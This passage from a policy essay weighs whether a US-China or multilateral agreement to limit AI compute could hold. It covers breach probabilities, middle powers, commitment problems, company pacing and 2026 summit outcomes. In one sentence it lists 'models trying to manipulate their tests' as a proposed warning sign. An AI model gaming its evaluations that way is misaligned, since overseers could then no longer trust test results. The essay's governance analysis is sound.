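A breach by one party gives the others a reason to follow, so their decisions would not be independent. Suppose that after a first breach, each of the other four parties has a 50% chance of breaking the agreement too. The chance of a first breach is still 14% a year, but if one happens, there is a 94% chance that at least one other party follows.

Fear of a breach could have the same effect. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is restrained. That confidence is harder to reach with more parties. In the earlier example with a 35% risk of catastrophe from a lone breakout, a country should comply only if it is at least 92% sure that its rival will. If any one of four rivals could do the same damage, the country would need to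 be about 98% sure of each.

Some causes of a breach, such as a war or a sudden discovery, would affect every party at once. If each party's own risk stays the same, these shared causes make breaches rarer but more serious. In the extreme case, where all five parties would break the agreement in the same years, the chance of a breach would be 3% a year instead of 14%, but every breach would end the whole agreement.

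Shared monitoring, on the other hand, deters all the parties. If it halved each one's chance of a breach, the yearly chance that at least one of five parties commits a breach would fall from 14% to 7%. More parties also mean more intelligence agencies looking for each covert project. If one agency has a 10% chance of finding a project each year, the project has a 73% chance of staying hidden for three years. With four such agencies working independently, that falls to 28%. The real benefit would be smaller, since the agencies would rely on many of the same satellite images and chip records and so miss some of the same evidence.

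Finding a breach is useful only if someone acts on it, and each party may prefer to leave a burdensome response to the others. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, cannot punish countries itself, but it publishes lists of those with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then become more cautious about doing business with them. Chip sellers and cloud companies could treat violators of a compute agreement in a similar way. This would spread the burden of enforcement, but it would work much too slowly against a breakout that took weeks.

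### Few parties could break out

Most parties would not come close to dominance by violating an agreement. By RAND's 2025 estimate, countries other than the United States and China had 11% of the world's compute between them. Suppose a country with 1% of the total openly put all of it into AI research. Under the square-root rule, it would move at about a seventh of the speed of legal research using half the world's compute, so a takeoff that took the legal research 18 months would take this country more than ten years. Even if every country except the United States and China pooled its chips, takeoff would take them just over three years.

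If only two of five parties could break out, the yearly chance of a breach that threatened the others would be 6%, compared with 14% if all five could. A small country could still break out if it stole the weights of an expert-level model late in takeoff, when little research remained.

Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which supply the chip industry, do not have enough compute to break out themselves, but they could help another country do so. A cheater that wanted newly made leading chips would need both a chip factory and a memory maker to break the rules, which makes a breakout harder. If each had an independent 3% chance of breaking them in a given year, the chance that both did in the same year would be 0.09%. But a single smuggler or cloud company can provide chips that already exist, and China is trying to build its own supply chain. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent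 said in November that China was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The companies that matter most are also few. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia as taking part in a White House meeting on AI safety in September. Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, and other countries would check the results. This limits the number of signatories, but a government can promise only what it can make its companies do. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that private companies own the American laboratories and data centres, that courts would hear their claims, and that formal treaties need the Senate's consent. China can direct its companies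 more easily, but Friedman thinks it is poorly suited to independent auditing and to being truthful about military-linked work.

Plan A would also increase the number of capable parties, because it aims to let other companies and countries catch up with the leaders so that nobody has a monopoly. In its scenario, countries other than the United States and China hold 45% of the world's compute by 2040. Little research would then remain before superintelligence, and a country with 5% of the world's compute could do research at about a third of the speed of a legal effort using half of it. Spreading AI widely makes it harder for any one country to dominate, but it also means that more countries have to be monitored.

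### What middle powers might do

According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo would begin with an agreement between the United States and China and eventually include every country that has a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. The other countries have good reasons to join. A loss of control of AI anywhere would harm them, and they are unlikely to win a race. Plan A would also give them published research and time to build their own industries.

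But a country outside the agreement would get much of the same protection without accepting inspections, and could earn money from companies that wanted to avoid them. Chinese companies already get around export controls by renting chips abroad, and days before the November summit, the United States moved to stop several countries from providing that access, as Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reported. A compute agreement would need similar rules for its own members' customers.

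Middle powers could demand large concessions in return for cooperating. Friedman expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union to bargain over exemptions, access to technology, security guarantees and their industries' profits, and criticises Plan A for assuming that worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy". Canada and Mongolia would have particular reason to ask for guarantees, because they would host data centres that a neighbouring great power could destroy. Friedman has a good point, but the suppliers could also use their leverage to help an agreement. Selling chips only to countries that join would make staying outside much less attractive.

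Middle powers might also act as guarantors by providing inspectors or settling disputes between the United States and China, but both countries would have to accept decisions they disliked. In Plan A's scenario, countries ban a training method if most of them think it unsafe, with votes weighted by bargaining power. If the weights were shares of compute, the United States would win every vote by itself on RAND's 2025 figures. On Plan A's figures for 2040, neither it nor China would have a majority, so the other countries could settle any disagreement between the two by voting together.

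*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique to which AI Futures Project replied, doubts that the United States or China would give other countries the deciding vote. It says that China in particular would object if democracies could outvote it, and that a procedure acceptable to one country would tend to be unacceptable to the other. A commenter argued that, whatever the plan says about spreading power, the governments and companies carrying it out could do better for themselves by agreeing on a version that leaves out everyone else, including less powerful countries.

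### Who stays ahead

Friedman's main objection to Plan A is that a shared danger does not ensure that both sides would accept the deal. China would get access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and a position near the frontier of AI, which are the concessions most likely to make Washington reject the deal. If the agreement preserved a decisive American lead, China would see it as containment. Better verification cannot solve this, because it shows only whether the parties are keeping their promises.

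A country may also accept terms today that no longer suit it later. The political scientist Robert Powell explained in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) how this can cause wars that leave both sides worse off. A state that is growing stronger may offer generous terms now, but it cannot bind itself to keep them once it is strong enough to demand more. A declining state that expects this may fight while it still has the advantage. Similarly, the leader in AI may prefer to race now if an agreement would let its rival catch up and then renegotiate.

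Gan's payoffs can show when this would happen. Survival is again worth 1 and full control adds 4. An agreement costs 0.2 and has a 10% chance of catastrophe, while a race costs 0.8 and has a chance q. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the control in a race today, but only 50% once its rival had caught up. If the agreement gives it a share s, it will sign today only if:

0.9 × (1 + 4s) − 0.2 ≥ (1 − q) × 4.6 − 0.8

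After catching up, the rival will keep the agreement only if:

0.9 × [1 + 4(1 − s)] − 0.2 ≥ (1 − q) × 3 − 0.8

| Chance of catastrophe in a race | Smallest share the leader accepts today | Largest share it can keep after its rival catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 67% |
| 20% | 61% | 75% |
| 40% | 35% | 92% |

If a race is no more dangerous than the agreement, no division of control works. Both countries would prefer an 80:20 split to a race today, but once the weaker one had caught up, it would rather race than keep that split. The leader can foresee this, so it refuses to sign. If a race has a 40% chance of catastrophe, a wide range of divisions would last, including an equal one. In this example, the risk only has to be slightly above 13% for some division to work.

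The example leaves out secret cheating and the cost of monitoring, and its values for survival and control are as arbitrary as before. Still, it suggests that the bargaining problem depends heavily on how dangerous the two governments think a race would be. AI Futures Project expects China's leaders to take superintelligence more seriously as the stakes become clearer. Friedman replies that they might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to better AI from an international consortium, since the Communist Party sees technological self-reliance as essential to its security. The table leaves out that preference, which would make an agreement less attractive to China.

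Plan A's threat to destroy both countries' data centres partly addresses the commitment problem. Because the United States would hold most of the reserve chips, China would have much less to gain if the agreement collapsed after it had caught up. But China would keep everything it had learned from published research, so the reserves could restore the American advantage in chips but not in methods. The United States would also have to trust that the data centres would really be destroyed.

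China may not think it needs a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that China leads the United States in batteries, electricity, industrial and humanoid robots, and many other kinds of manufacturing. Its leaders may doubt that a lead of about eight months in AI would let the United States dominate everything else, and the benefits of a deal would then be hard to weigh above the burdens of one of the most intrusive agreements in history. In reply, a Plan A co-author conceded that the argument for China wanting a deal would be much weaker if China caught up or did not believe that a gap of a few months could be fatal. The United States would then have more reason to want a deal, because the country falling behind usually has more to gain from one.

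This reply is reasonable, but a deal requires both countries to want it at the same time. If China will sign only when it fears permanent defeat, and the United States only when it fears losing its lead, both may rarely be willing at once. Uncertainty about who is winning could help, since both could then fear defeat.

Kokotajlo also gives the leader a reason to sign that does not depend on China. Superintelligence, unlike nuclear weapons, could help a president or a company take control of the country, so many Americans might want an agreement that also constrained their own side. He expects the resulting cooperation to resemble the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union more than a conventional treaty. Hundreds of American and Chinese officials would be in constant contact, adjusting the terms as conditions changed, even while their countries spied on each other.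 That would reduce the need to decide in advance how to divide all future benefits. But the wartime alliance had a common enemy, and it ended soon after that enemy's defeat.

Wagman proposes that the countries agree on warning signs instead of negotiating over speed. These signs could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research by itself, sharp increases in the use of chips, or models trying to manipulate their tests. When they appeared, specified kinds of development would slow or stop. This is easier to negotiate than a permanent speed limit because neither country would have to accept a fixed rank. But the leader would usually reach the warning signs first, so the restrictions would apply to it while its rival caught up. The countries would then have to settle their relative position after all, probably with less time to do it.

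### Voluntary pacing by AI companies

Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. If the leading developer is two months ahead of the next, a six-month pause delays the most advanced AI by at most two months unless the others pause too. In September, Amodei proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies and governments in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Amodei said some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

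Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering making the accord binding. Audits could help verify a later agreement, but they do not by themselves slow AI development.

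Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further and outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block dangerous training or releases. It would also impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help develop its successors. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. As first steps, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks for its next model and adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment.

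Lifland describes the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much these measures would delay two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research (median) | Delay to automated white-collar work (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

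The six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic loses much less than six weeks of progress because the rest of its research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again with each new AI model. The estimates for the longer waiting period generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. All the figures are uncertain.

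Lifland and Amodei also disagree about whether the United States can slow down enough by itself. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small" and says little about international coordination in the November essay. Lifland infers from this that Amodei considers a domestic slowdown sufficient. In September, Amodei had written that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. If that is right, the United States might barely be able to slow down enough alone, since a leader that halts in Gan's model can stay ahead for up to about a year. If reducing the risk would take many years, as Lifland thinks, no plausible American lead is long enough. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume as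 slowly as it could without losing.

*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, including three bills to tighten chip controls. But it objects to Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front so that other companies will copy its safety practices, because this also encourages them to race. Anthropic's example may well improve safety practices elsewhere, but it cannot guarantee that other companies will slow down. A company that expected its rivals to keep up their pace would have little reason to accept a long delay.

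Domestic rules might still make an international agreement easier. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. American rules would let China see what it was being asked to accept, and slowing American companies would leave Chinese ones with less to copy, at least for a while. But if China did not match the rules, the United States would have lost some of its lead.

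### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a communication channel for serious incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each country would tell the other. A working channel could help prevent a false alarm from ending an agreement, but no such agreement exists yet.

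The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how this would work. In the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. That account mentions no limit on compute, and neither government has announced one.

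Other American statements that week were less favourable to a compute agreement. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States would "oppose any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the summit. Xi's call for coordination and Trump's resistance to regulation fit AI Futures Project's view that the country that is behind has more reason to want a deal. However, public statements are weak evidence of what either would accept in private.

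These results are closer to what Friedman recommends than to Plan A. Friedman would start with narrow commitments, such as crisis hotlines, human control over the use of nuclear weapons, advance notice of certain activities and limited access to declared civilian data centres. In return, he would offer some relief from export controls. Small commitments would let each country test the other without risking its position. The two governments have so far announced a hotline and a general principle about military AI, neither of which requires inspections. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the main unresolved issues are tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
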